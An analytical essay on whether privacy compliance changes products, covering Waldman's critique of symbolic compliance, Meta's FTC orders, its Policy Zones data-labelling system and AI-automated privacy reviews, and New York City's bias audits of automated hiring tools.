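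*When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, describes how compliance structures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations. Krieger, Best and Edelman then analysed a representative sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge inferred fair treatment from the existence of a structure without examining how it worked. Judges may skip that examination when an employee's case is already weak, which would produce the same pattern. A simple preference for employers is unlikely to explain it, because the pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges.

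Complaint procedures can still be useful under this theory. One that is run honestly can help people who would never go to court. The problem arises when nobody outside the company checks whether its procedure is run honestly.

### How far has privacy law gone down this road?

Waldman argues that privacy law is following the same path. He drew on interviews, a survey, industry conferences, webinars and demonstrations of compliance software. His evidence is stronger for the early stages than for the later ones.

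| Stage | What Waldman found in privacy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vague law | Article 25 of the GDPR does not spell out privacy by design, and the FTC demands "adequate" notice without defining it | Strong, since anyone can read the texts |
| Framing by professionals | Guidebooks, courses and trade groups dwell on fines and lawsuits against the company | Fairly strong, though he chose the examples |
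| Structures | Checklists, templates, privacy policies and audits spread through the industry | Strong that they exist, weaker that they are hollow |
| Managerialization | Compliance staff and software vendors decide what is enough, and vendors advertise speed and lower audit costs | Moderate |
| Use against claims | 11 of 13 compliance professionals agreed that they document everything in case someone comes after the company | Weak, because the group is small and no claims appear |
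| Deference | The FTC has cited industry customs and privacy seals, and accepted assessments that rest on companies' own statements | Partial, as Waldman says himself |

When the FTC settles a privacy case, it often orders the company to hire an independent assessor, who reports about every two years. Unlike an ordinary auditor, who examines the evidence and draws conclusions from it, the assessor starts from management's statements and measures them against goals that management has usually helped to set.

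In Google's first assessment, in 2012, the assessor concluded that the company had a process for identifying privacy risks. The conclusion closely followed the wording of the FTC's order, and the assessor supported it with Google's answers to the assessor's questions. The public copy has deletions, so the assessor may have seen more evidence. Even so, an outside assessor who relies on the company's own description adds little to it. Facebook, now Meta, went through similar assessments before the US government sued it in 2019.

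The seals show that a regulator can also back away from deference. TRUSTe issued badges to websites whose privacy policies met its standards, and in a 2000 case the FTC mentioned that the defendant held a seal from such an organisation. Mentioning a seal is only the first step towards deference, and in 2014 the FTC sued TRUSTe for failing to carry out the yearly checks it had promised. American courts, by contrast, wrote employers' procedures into a legal defence. When Waldman published his article, the GDPR had applied for less than two years, and he thought regulators and lawmakers could still change course.

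### Who was asked, and about what

Bamberger and Mulligan's findings conflict with Waldman's less than they first appear to. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out leaders of the privacy profession, and Waldman counts only nine of them in the American part of their work. Leaders of a young profession have reason to describe it favorably. They also know more about the policies they wrote than about what engineers did with them.

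Engineers are better witnesses to what happened in their own teams, but they miss what happened before a project reached them. If a privacy officer talks an executive out of tracking children's locations, the team that would have built the feature may never hear of it. Waldman found about a third of his interviewees through other interviewees, which tends to produce a sample of similar people. He largely left in-house lawyers out of this stage of the research, so he heard little from the lawyers closest to engineering work. He does not present his sample as representative, and says only that the officers' vision may not have reached the whole industry.

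Neither project examined products systematically, for instance by comparing designs before and after a review. Waldman does discuss several finished products. The first version of the mobile game Pokémon Go, for example, obtained full access to the Google account of anyone who signed in with one, including email and stored documents. The developers called this an error. A review should catch that kind of error, but Waldman picked products that had already caused a scandal, and problems that reviewers fix before release rarely make the news.

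Bamberger and Mulligan disagree with Waldman mainly over managerialization. They see promise in it because privacy gets a budget and executives' attention once it is part of ordinary management. Waldman argues that it replaces the law's goals with the company's. Who is right probably depends on whether a privacy problem harms the company as well as its users. A data breach harms both, so an officer who talks about company risk will get money for encryption. Tracking people to target advertisements may trouble users but earns the company money, so the same officer has a much weaker argument against it. This would also explain why so many of the engineers in Waldman's research thought privacy meant security.

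### What a strong regulator adds

One of Waldman's findings fits both accounts. Many of the engineers who took privacy seriously worked at companies where regulators had intervened forcefully, and they could describe specific ways they built privacy into products. One remembered when the company was under a consent decree, a settlement that imposes continuing legal obligations, and said nobody wanted to be responsible for another.

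Google and Facebook were both under FTC orders, but Google's engineers still described a weak privacy team. Waldman concludes that orders work better when they demand specific structural changes and executives commit to them than when they bring only a simple fine or one or two new hires.

He also compared two large technology companies. At the first, executives cared about privacy and other social responsibilities, and engineers reported fixing privacy problems and even delaying or cancelling launches that did not meet the company's standards. At the second, executives did not care, and engineers struggled to say what privacy was. The delayed and cancelled launches are the strongest evidence in either project that privacy work changed products. But the evidence comes from engineers' own accounts, he does not name the companies, and executives who care about privacy may also hire engineers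 who do.

Whether ambiguous rules give privacy officers influence may also depend on how often regulators enforce them. If a regulator often brings public cases, companies must keep guessing what a vague rule requires, and a good privacy officer becomes valuable. If cases are rare, each company can keep its own interpretation for years. By the FTC's own count, it brought about ten privacy cases a year, and a former general counsel told Waldman that the low risk of enforcement was a reason not to push engineers to change designs. Some of the officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed owed their jobs to FTC action against their employers, so their sample probably overrepresented companies that had faced such action.

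### What would real compliance look like?

Critics can fairly ask what standard Waldman expects compliance staff to meet. He calls a structure symbolic when it lacks the substance of privacy law, but he also says the law is too vague to show what that substance is. An officer who reads his work still doesn't know whether to let the support assistant's developers keep conversations for six months or twelve.

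Waldman argues, in part, that privacy officers should look to the law's purpose, which is to protect people, rather than to reducing the company's exposure. This rules out some bad practices but leaves most design choices open. He also reports two more hopeful views. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that the GDPR's vague terms become clear when read with official guidance. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, also legal scholars, argue that lawyers can work out what counts as "adequate" from the FTC's accumulated settlements. Waldman replies that this takes years, during which companies' own interpretations become established.

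His criticism is stronger when it concerns reviews that could not have changed anything, whatever the law meant. A review is ineffective if it comes after the engineers have finished, covers only hacking and never leads to a design being sent back, and one can see this without knowing the correct storage period. A company could check its own reviews by counting how many designs the reviewers altered, delayed or refused. A low count might mean that engineers had learned to submit good designs, so someone would also have to read a sample of the approvals.

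### What has the GDPR changed?

Research on the GDPR has grown quickly, but most of it doesn't trace how a legal duty affects a product. In *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for empirical studies of EU data protection law published between 1995 and March 2022 and found 380 papers before screening. They sorted the studies' evidence into perceptions of the law, its effects, its wider impact and its clarity. They found the evidence scattered across disciplines that rarely used one another's results.

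The European Commission's two-year review of the GDPR claimed overall success, citing a survey of public awareness and counts of regulators' actions. A well-known article in *Wired* reached the opposite verdict, also by counting cases and fines. None of these measures shows whether engineers built anything differently.

Li and colleagues cite one study of what got built, in which Janßen and colleagues used data on 4.1 million apps and found that the arrival of new ones fell by half after the GDPR. If this is right, the law changed which products exist. But the drop doesn't show whether the missing apps would have mistreated people's data or merely had owners who feared the paperwork, or whether privacy staff played any part. Li and colleagues' search ended eight months before ChatGPT came out, so their review could not cover privacy work on the current generation of AI products.

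### Impact assessments

When a company does an impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, it must describe the planned processing, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and list measures to reduce them. It must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before starting.

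This review gate has a useful list of questions, but much depends on whose risk the company assesses. The privacy lawyers and professionals who spoke to Waldman at industry events all knew that "risk" in the GDPR means risk to individuals. Several added that in practice company programmes drift towards assessing the company's own risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. One consultant said that companies judge risk by their size and by how big a target they are.

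A privacy review's effect on the design can depend on whether the team asks what could happen to the company or to its customers. Suppose a company is training a support assistant on customer messages, and some customers mention illnesses when explaining why they are returning a product. A team focused on the company may note that a regulator could object, then update the privacy notice and record its reasons. A team focused on the customers may note that the model could repeat someone's diagnosis to a stranger, then filter out health details before training. Both teams can produce a completed assessment on request, but only the second has changed the dataset.

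Companies don't have to publish their privacy assessments, so outsiders can seldom tell whether an assessment changed the design or only described it. A regulator could find out by asking for the design the team first submitted and the one it released. If the two match in case after case, the assessments are probably only describing decisions the teams had already made.

An assessment also goes out of date. Article 35 requires the company to review it at least when the risk changes, but Wang and Groth heard that some teams treat one early approval as lasting permission. A company could prevent this by blocking new data sources in its data system until a reviewer has reopened the assessment.

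### Privacy champions

Privacy officers are too few to attend every design meeting, so some companies appoint privacy champions. These are engineers or product managers who look after privacy in their own team alongside their normal work. Unlike embedded specialists, they are not privacy professionals. Their main advantage is being present when the team makes small decisions, so their teammates don't have to recognise a legal problem and seek help.

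The officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's research favoured a similar network, with people trained in privacy placed throughout the business. Such a network can fail. One engineer in Waldman's research said that his company had assigned a privacy contact to his team, but that the contact never got in touch. High staff turnover made things worse, because privacy champions who leave take their knowledge with them.

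The most encouraging example comes from a large financial services firm, where design teams included a risk and security representative and a colleague with a finance background. According to an engineer there, the finance colleague changed the product by explaining how people like him used it, how fast they worked and how cluttered their desks were. Waldman suggests that a privacy representative could influence a design in the same way. That seems plausible, but the finance colleague was helping the team make a product that customers would like better, while a privacy champion will often ask for less data or a later launch. Champions also usually answer to the same manager who set the deadline, so they probably need someone outside the team, such as the privacy officer, who can hold up a release when they raise a problem.

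## What happened when Meta built privacy review into its software?

Meta now has software that automatically blocks some forbidden uses of personal data, and its privacy reviews rely less on human reviewers and more on questionnaires and AI than they used to. Both changes took place under FTC orders, which fits Waldman's finding that engineers took privacy more seriously where regulators had intervened forcefully.

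### What the FTC ordered

The FTC issued its first order against Facebook, now Meta, in 2012. It settled charges that Facebook had shared information with outside developers even when users had restricted it to a limited audience. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a privacy programme with outside assessments. In 2019 the US government sued, alleging that Facebook had misled users again and failed to maintain an adequate programme. The company settled and accepted a stricter order.

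The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Facebook to assess the privacy risks of any new or modified product, service or practice that uses personal information before launching it. Facebook must also record the result, such as approval, approval with conditions or rejection. If the risk is material, as it may be for products that target children or use health data, staff must write a fuller report. That report lists the safeguards, such as collecting less data, that the company knew about but did not adopt, and explains why it rejected each one. The list is probably the most useful part of the review, because it's hard to write without considering a different design.

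The order doesn't specify when reviewers should reject a change. The law firm Kelley Drye pointed out that Facebook could still make changes with serious privacy effects, and that the review only slowed the decision and made the company deliberate.

The outside assessments became stricter. Earlier assessments started from management's own statements, but now no finding may rely primarily on them. The assessor must also explain why the evidence is sufficient. Facebook chooses the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and can remove one only if a majority of the board's independent privacy committee agrees. The committee meets with the assessor every quarter, partly without executives present.

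Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the company's compliance officers must certify every quarter that the programme complies. They may rely solely on their own knowledge, certifications from more junior staff, and summaries of reviews and incidents. An executive who didn't probe further could therefore sign in good faith while the programme was failing.

### A promise the company could not check

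Privacy reviews examine products one at a time, but a duty called purpose limitation still applies when data move from one product to another. A company may use personal data only for the purposes for which it collected them, or for compatible ones. In an example from the 2019 lawsuit, Facebook asked users for their phone numbers to secure their accounts, then also used the numbers for advertising. The 2020 order forbids this for older numbers that the company's "source tagging system" identifies as given for security, so the ban works only if Facebook knows where each number came from.

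A form can't supply that knowledge. Suppose the security team truthfully writes on its review form that phone numbers will be used only to protect accounts. A year later, a second team copies the numbers into a table of contact details. A third joins that table to purchase records, and a fourth trains an advertising model on the result. When asked what data the model uses, the fourth team answers "contact and purchase data", which is correct as far as it knows. The company has then broken its promise about the phone numbers, even though no team lied.

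Engineers can also write a check into each piece of code that reads the data, but any code they overlook goes unchecked. The FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* describes such a gap in Messenger Kids, a chat app for children under 13. Facebook told parents that children could talk only to contacts the parents had approved. But on Android, when a child started a group chat with several contacts, the app did not check whether those contacts were approved to talk to each other. According to the FTC, the gap lasted from June 2018 to July 2019.

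In 2021, privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising business wrote a memo to the company's leaders, which the news site Motherboard published in April 2022. The engineers wrote that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Leaked memo*) and could not confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose". They added that "this is exactly what regulators expect us to do" (quoted in Information Age's *Facebook has lost control of your data*).

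Franceschi-Bicchierai (2022), in *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data*, reported that Facebook engineers compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked how anyone could get it back into the bottle. Carroll (2022), in *Leak Reveals Facebook Data Management At Odds with GDPR*, noted that some data from people who had opted out was still "used in training but not in ranking or targeting", and that an efficient way to filter those people out would take "multiple years" to build.

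A Facebook spokesperson replied that it was "simply inaccurate to conclude" that the memo showed the company could not comply with privacy rules, according to IAPP's *Leaked document suggests difficulty of controlling collected user data*. The memo was partly a plan for coming regulations, and engineers seeking a large budget have some reason to describe the current system harshly. But they were writing for their own leaders, who could check their claims, and had little to gain from inventing a problem.

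In its first report, in July 2021, the FTC's assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, found that the foundations of an effective programme were in place but that "substantial additional work" was necessary. The public version hides most of the details, so it isn't clear whether Protiviti had found the same problem as the engineers. But the order had required the new privacy programme to be running by October 2020, so Facebook's reviewers were probably approving some products while its engineers could not reliably trace the data behind them.

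### How Policy Zones works

Meta has since built a set of tools called Privacy Aware Infrastructure. Its central part, Policy Zones, attaches a label to data and makes the label travel with the data from system to system. Meta (2024) describes how engineers introduce a new restriction, in four steps:

1. They find where the data enters the company's systems, with help from a machine learning classifier, and label it. The label is tied to rules about allowed purposes.
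2. They trace where the data goes, using data lineage, a map of which tables and programs take data from which others.
3. They settle each flow on the map. If the purpose is allowed, the destination gets the same label. If it is forbidden, they block the flow. If the restricted data isn't really used or passed on, they mark the flow as "reclassified" and the label stops there.
4. They run the checks in a mode that only logs violations, so that nothing breaks. Once they have dealt with the violations, they switch on enforcement, and the system refuses any new flow that breaks the rules.

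Meta (2025) gives an example from Messenger, which records facts such as when a message was delivered. The program that collects these records labels them as messaging data. Suppose an engineer writes a query that counts each user's messages per day and saves the totals in a new table. Software identifies which tables the query will read and write, and a second service compares the tables' labels and purposes. If the rules permit the flow, this service issues a signed digital token, which the data warehouse checks before releasing any data. If the new table lacks the label, the engineer sees an error message with suggested fixes.

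In the phone number example, the advertising team's training job would fail even if the team had never heard of the original promise, because the security team's label would have followed the numbers through both intermediate tables. A review form can't track data this way, because it records only what one team knew when it filled in the form.

The system was hard to build. Meta's engineers report that integrating it took years and that a complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. Marsala's conference talk, *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (2025), was about early versions that had failed. In *Policy Zones* (2025), Waye, another Meta engineer, said the main challenges included translating privacy restrictions into code and "label creep", in which restrictions spread to data that doesn't need them.

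One of these difficulties is legal. The first version could express intricate policies, but engineers struggled to understand why it had blocked them. Meta replaced it with plain labels and moved most of the subtleties into reclassification, the rules for when engineers may remove a label. These rules differ by label and can include a privacy-preserving technique such as differential privacy or a routine review by human experts. People therefore still make the difficult judgments, and a careless exception would let data through as easily as a careless signature on a form.

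The evidence that all this works comes from Meta, whose engineers count millions of datasets, tens of millions of data flows a day and trillions of consent checks an hour. Those figures measure how much the system is used. The number of flows it has blocked, or of products that teams redesigned because of it, would be better evidence that it changes what engineers build.

### What the labels can do for model training

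A training job goes through similar checks. It takes on the labels of the data it reads and passes them to its intermediate tables and to the finished model. Meta also assigns models a "model type" that describes their business purpose. The type for a spam filter carries the messaging label, so the filter is allowed to train on messaging data. If advertising is not an allowed purpose for that data, the system should stop an advertising model from training on it.

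The system checks the job as a whole, much as it checks a database query without looking at each row. It can record that a model learned from messaging data, but a company would still need extraction tests to find what the model memorised about a particular person, and retraining to remove it.

Engineers can also override the labels that the system infers for a training job. Meta restricts who may create or remove labels and runs tools that check them, but an override still depends on somebody's judgment. Most queries in the warehouse use SQL, a database language that software can analyse easily, but some steps run as ordinary code, which is harder to track. Where Meta can't yet follow the data through these steps, it has gone back to storing restricted data separately.

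General-purpose models may be the hardest case because a chatbot, unlike a spam filter, can help with almost anything. Under Meta's principle that restrictions may never loosen as data moves, a chatbot trained on ten kinds of restricted data would inherit the restrictions on all ten. The company would have to leave the data out, limit the chatbot, or justify removing the labels. Policy Zones can enforce any of these choices but can't determine which is lawful.

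### An instant decision for most products

In 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including the privacy reviews that the FTC requires. Under the old system, human assessors had to approve an update before a team could release it to billions of users.

Under the new system, the team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet, and the team confirms before launch that it has met them. People review a project if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, but this is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether it happens.

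Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", although he saw room for some automation. A former executive, speaking anonymously, expected that launching faster with less scrutiny would cause more harm.

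Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated system's decisions. The documents NPR saw seem to conflict with the first claim, since Meta was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could cut duplicated work if people checked the results.

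The disagreement is largely about who recognises a new risk. Meta's reply works if product teams can tell that a project is novel and then ask a person to review it. The interviews and the German experiment give little reason to expect that. Auditing the automated decisions would catch some mistakes, but if the audit comes after launch, a model may already have been trained on the data.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, go further and argue that AI can't identify new risks at all, because it only repeats patterns from its training. That seems too strong for current models, which can find problems nobody has listed for them. Their better argument is that a system trained on Meta's past approvals would learn Meta's past tolerance for risk. Human reviewers can have the same fault, as when Meta staff approved permissive chatbot guidelines. Schroeder and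 Tobin-Miyaji also see the automation as part of a longer retreat from safety work that included dissolving Meta's Responsible AI unit in 2023.

Meta's own account, published in March 2026, described a larger role for people. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote that AI prefills forms, finds the relevant legal requirements and scans proposals and code for problems. In most cases AI does "a first pass" while experts double-check for accuracy and focus on the hardest questions. Protti described manual work as the fallback rather than the default. The account doesn't specify whether an expert checks each decision before launch or only a sample afterwards, which matters more than how much of the form AI fills in.

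The number of reviews explains some of automation's appeal. According to Meta's *Privacy progress update*, the company reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If software decided 90% of them, people would have about 180 left to examine and could spend much more time on each. The FTC's order probably encouraged automation, because it requires a review of every modified product, however small the change, and doesn't require a person to do it.

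### Which parts are built in

| Part of Meta's programme | Kind of interface | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Zones | Built-in control | Which purposes to allow and when to remove a label |
| Standard technical solutions, for example for deleting data on time, with continuous checks | Built-in control | What the requirement is and which products it covers |
| Questionnaire and instant decision | Review gate based on a form, which AI assesses | How to describe the project and whether to ask for a human reviewer |
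| The team's confirmation that it has met the requirements | Form, unless software can test the result | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Quarterly certification | Form | Whether to look beyond the summaries |
| Independent assessment | Outside verifier | Which evidence to examine |

The two built-in controls handle duties that someone has already defined precisely. Meta says that after senior experts consider new kinds of product, including some AI products, it turns its decisions on them into standard internal requirements. This spares later teams from arguing the same question again, but it also means that one early decision, perhaps a poor one, can govern hundreds of later products without anyone revisiting it. In Edelman's theory, a company's procedures can come to stand in for the law, and software could speed up that process.

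The built-in controls could also make teams' answers on the forms more accurate. If a team answered that its project used no messaging data and its training job then requested some, the labels would show the mismatch. Meta already uses AI to look for code that may break its rules, so comparing questionnaires with actual data flows seems a natural next step. That comparison would not catch risks that don't show up in data flows, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice.

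### What regulators have done since

In 2023 the FTC proposed to stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the outside assessor confirmed in writing that Meta's privacy programme had no material gaps. The proposal would also have barred Meta from making money from data about users under 18. The FTC relied partly on Protiviti's findings, but *Round Three* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, noted that the redactions make it unclear which gaps Protiviti had found.

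Meta and the FTC have argued for more than three years about whether the agency may change the order, and the assessor does not yet have the power to hold back a launch. A federal judge ruled that he lacked jurisdiction to stop the FTC, but an appeals court reversed him in 2025, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. In November 2026, Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the court, not the FTC, has authority over the $5 billion settlement behind the 2020 order, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

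A state court has meanwhile imposed a far larger penalty for older conduct. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found it had misled users about data privacy, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). The case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook users' data, so the ruling doesn't show how well the automated reviews work. But a penalty that large gives Meta's lawyers a financial reason to check whether the company's public promises about data are true.

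The FTC could test the automated reviews without a new order. Meta must already give its assessor a quarterly list of every privacy decision and give the FTC a copy on request. The agency could use those lists to compare how often reviews led to rejections or conditions before and after the 2025 change.

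## Did mandatory bias audits change hiring systems?

Mandatory bias audits have produced a small public record and led some employers to stop using automated hiring tools, but there is little sign that anyone redesigned a tool because of one. The main evidence comes from New York City, which in July 2023 became the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The city requires employers to pay for the audits, but most lease their tools from vendors and usually can't change the models, and the vendors have no duty to change them.

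### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The term covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give people a score, category or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. It can include software that ranks CVs, but not spam filters.

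"Substantially assist" is open to interpretation, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed it in a 2023 rule. The rule covers an employer that relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight, and experience and education 30% each, needs an audit. It arguably doesn't if it keeps the same software but lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each.

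An employer covered by the law must obtain a bias audit no more than a year before using the tool and publish a summary on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

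The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool and must have no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor. The auditor compares how the tool treats men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Hispanic women. The law sets no passing score. An employer whose tool heavily favours men may publish that result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

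### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If a CV-screening tool selects 120 of 400 men and 50 of 250 women, the rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 20/30, or about 0.67.

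Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice works against one group. The tool in the example would have to put forward ten more women to reach 0.8. California officials used an 80% test in the early 1970s, and federal agencies adopted one in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

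Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, stress that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal enforcer, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". One weakness is that the ratio ignores how many people applied. If the tool puts forward 12 of 40 men and 5 of 25 women, the ratio is again 0.67, but a gap between groups this small could easily arise by chance. In a standard significance test, a score above 1.96 means that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. The score is 2.8 for the larger example and 0.9 for the smaller one. Conversely, if the tool puts forward 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the score is about 7.

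A disparity is also only the first step in a disparate impact case, a lawsuit that challenges a practice for its unequal effects. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, but the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an effective, less discriminatory alternative. A warehouse that tests whether applicants can lift heavy boxes may select far fewer women and still act lawfully if the job involves lifting. The impact ratio does not show whether a tool measures something the job requires.

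### How a good ratio can hide a disparity

The city's rule lets employers that use the same tool rely on one shared audit, provided they contribute whatever records they have. In the rule's example, a vendor gives the auditor records from several employers, and the auditor calculates a single set of ratios. The invented figures below show what can go wrong with a shared audit.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
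|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70 for women |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 0.70 for women |
| Pooled | 150 of 1,100 (13.6%) | 357 of 1,100 (32.5%) | 0.42 for men |

Each employer selects women at 70% of the men's rate, which is below the four-fifths threshold. In the pooled figures, women are selected at more than twice the men's rate. This happens because most of the women applied to employer B, which selects a much larger share of its applicants, while most of the men applied to employer A. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An auditor can avoid it by calculating the ratio for each employer or, better, for each job.

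Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a milder version in real data. They studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, scored between 2018 and 2022 by pymetrics, a vendor whose software judges applicants by how they play online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But when they checked each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those with adverse impact. They counted adverse impact only when the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was unlikely to arise by chance, so small samples don't explain the result.

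For tools that score people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers with thousands of applicants rarely interview half of them. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1, even if the twenty highest scores all belong to men.

The choice of cut-off can change which group appears to benefit. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants with a cut-off of 5, white applicants did better with a cut-off of 4, and the groups were nearly equal with a cut-off of 3. The estimates were imprecise, especially for the cut-off of 5, but an auditor who reported only one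 of the three results would have misled readers.

Missing data can also hide a disparity. Employers often don't know applicants' race or sex, for legal and practical reasons, and nearly 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 172 of 400 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.86. If it also selects 60 of another 200 applicants who didn't state their sex, and all 200 were women, the ratio would be 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often push a tool's ratio in a published audit below four-fifths.

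Auditors also have much freedom in choosing data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, note that the law lets a company use records from any place and period. Some published audits had racial breakdowns that made them doubt the data came from New York. The rule also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which usually means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Both researchers run a firm that sells audit software, so stricter rules might bring them business, but they were criticising their own industry's audits.

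### How many employers published an audit?

Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023 and search the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

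The missing reports don't prove that anyone broke the law. An employer may use no such tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues named "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. A company's lawyers probably influence this answer more than they influence anything in the tool itself. They can advise the company to give the score less weight, or simply to describe its hiring process differently, so that it needs no audit.

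Employers also have a reason to keep an unfavourable audit private. A published impact ratio of 0.67 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit and gives the EEOC a lead to investigate. Breaking the city's law costs at most about $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation, while a discrimination case can cost much more. They suggest that lawyers may advise clients that it is safer not to publish.

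The published results fit this explanation, since only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8. In a companion study, Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors. According to Wright and colleagues, these auditors believed that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The two findings are not directly comparable, because a report may contain thirty ratios and a tool fails if even one is low. Still, employers appear to publish favourable audits and hold back others. One employer had posted a report with two groups below 0.8 and taken it down before the students began their search.

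In a later, fuller count, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. The reports included only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some employers had replaced the first year's report with the second at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two to see whether a tool had improved unless someone had saved a copy of the first.

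### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DCWP had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results, but nobody had fully investigated them. Both reviews left out employers that had published nothing, where serious violations seem more likely.

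DCWP relied mostly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, adds that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A working helpline wouldn't fully solve the problem, because rejected applicants usually can't tell whether the employer used a tool, let alone how much weight it had.

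DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to examine audits more closely and to check that employers renew them every year. But it declined to look for violators no one had complained about or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller listed.

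That may change under the department's current commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing for companies, describes the department's bigger budget, larger staff, new data analysis division and early focus on algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in an autumn speech, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). A fine against an employer that had published no audit would be much stronger evidence of change than a budget increase.

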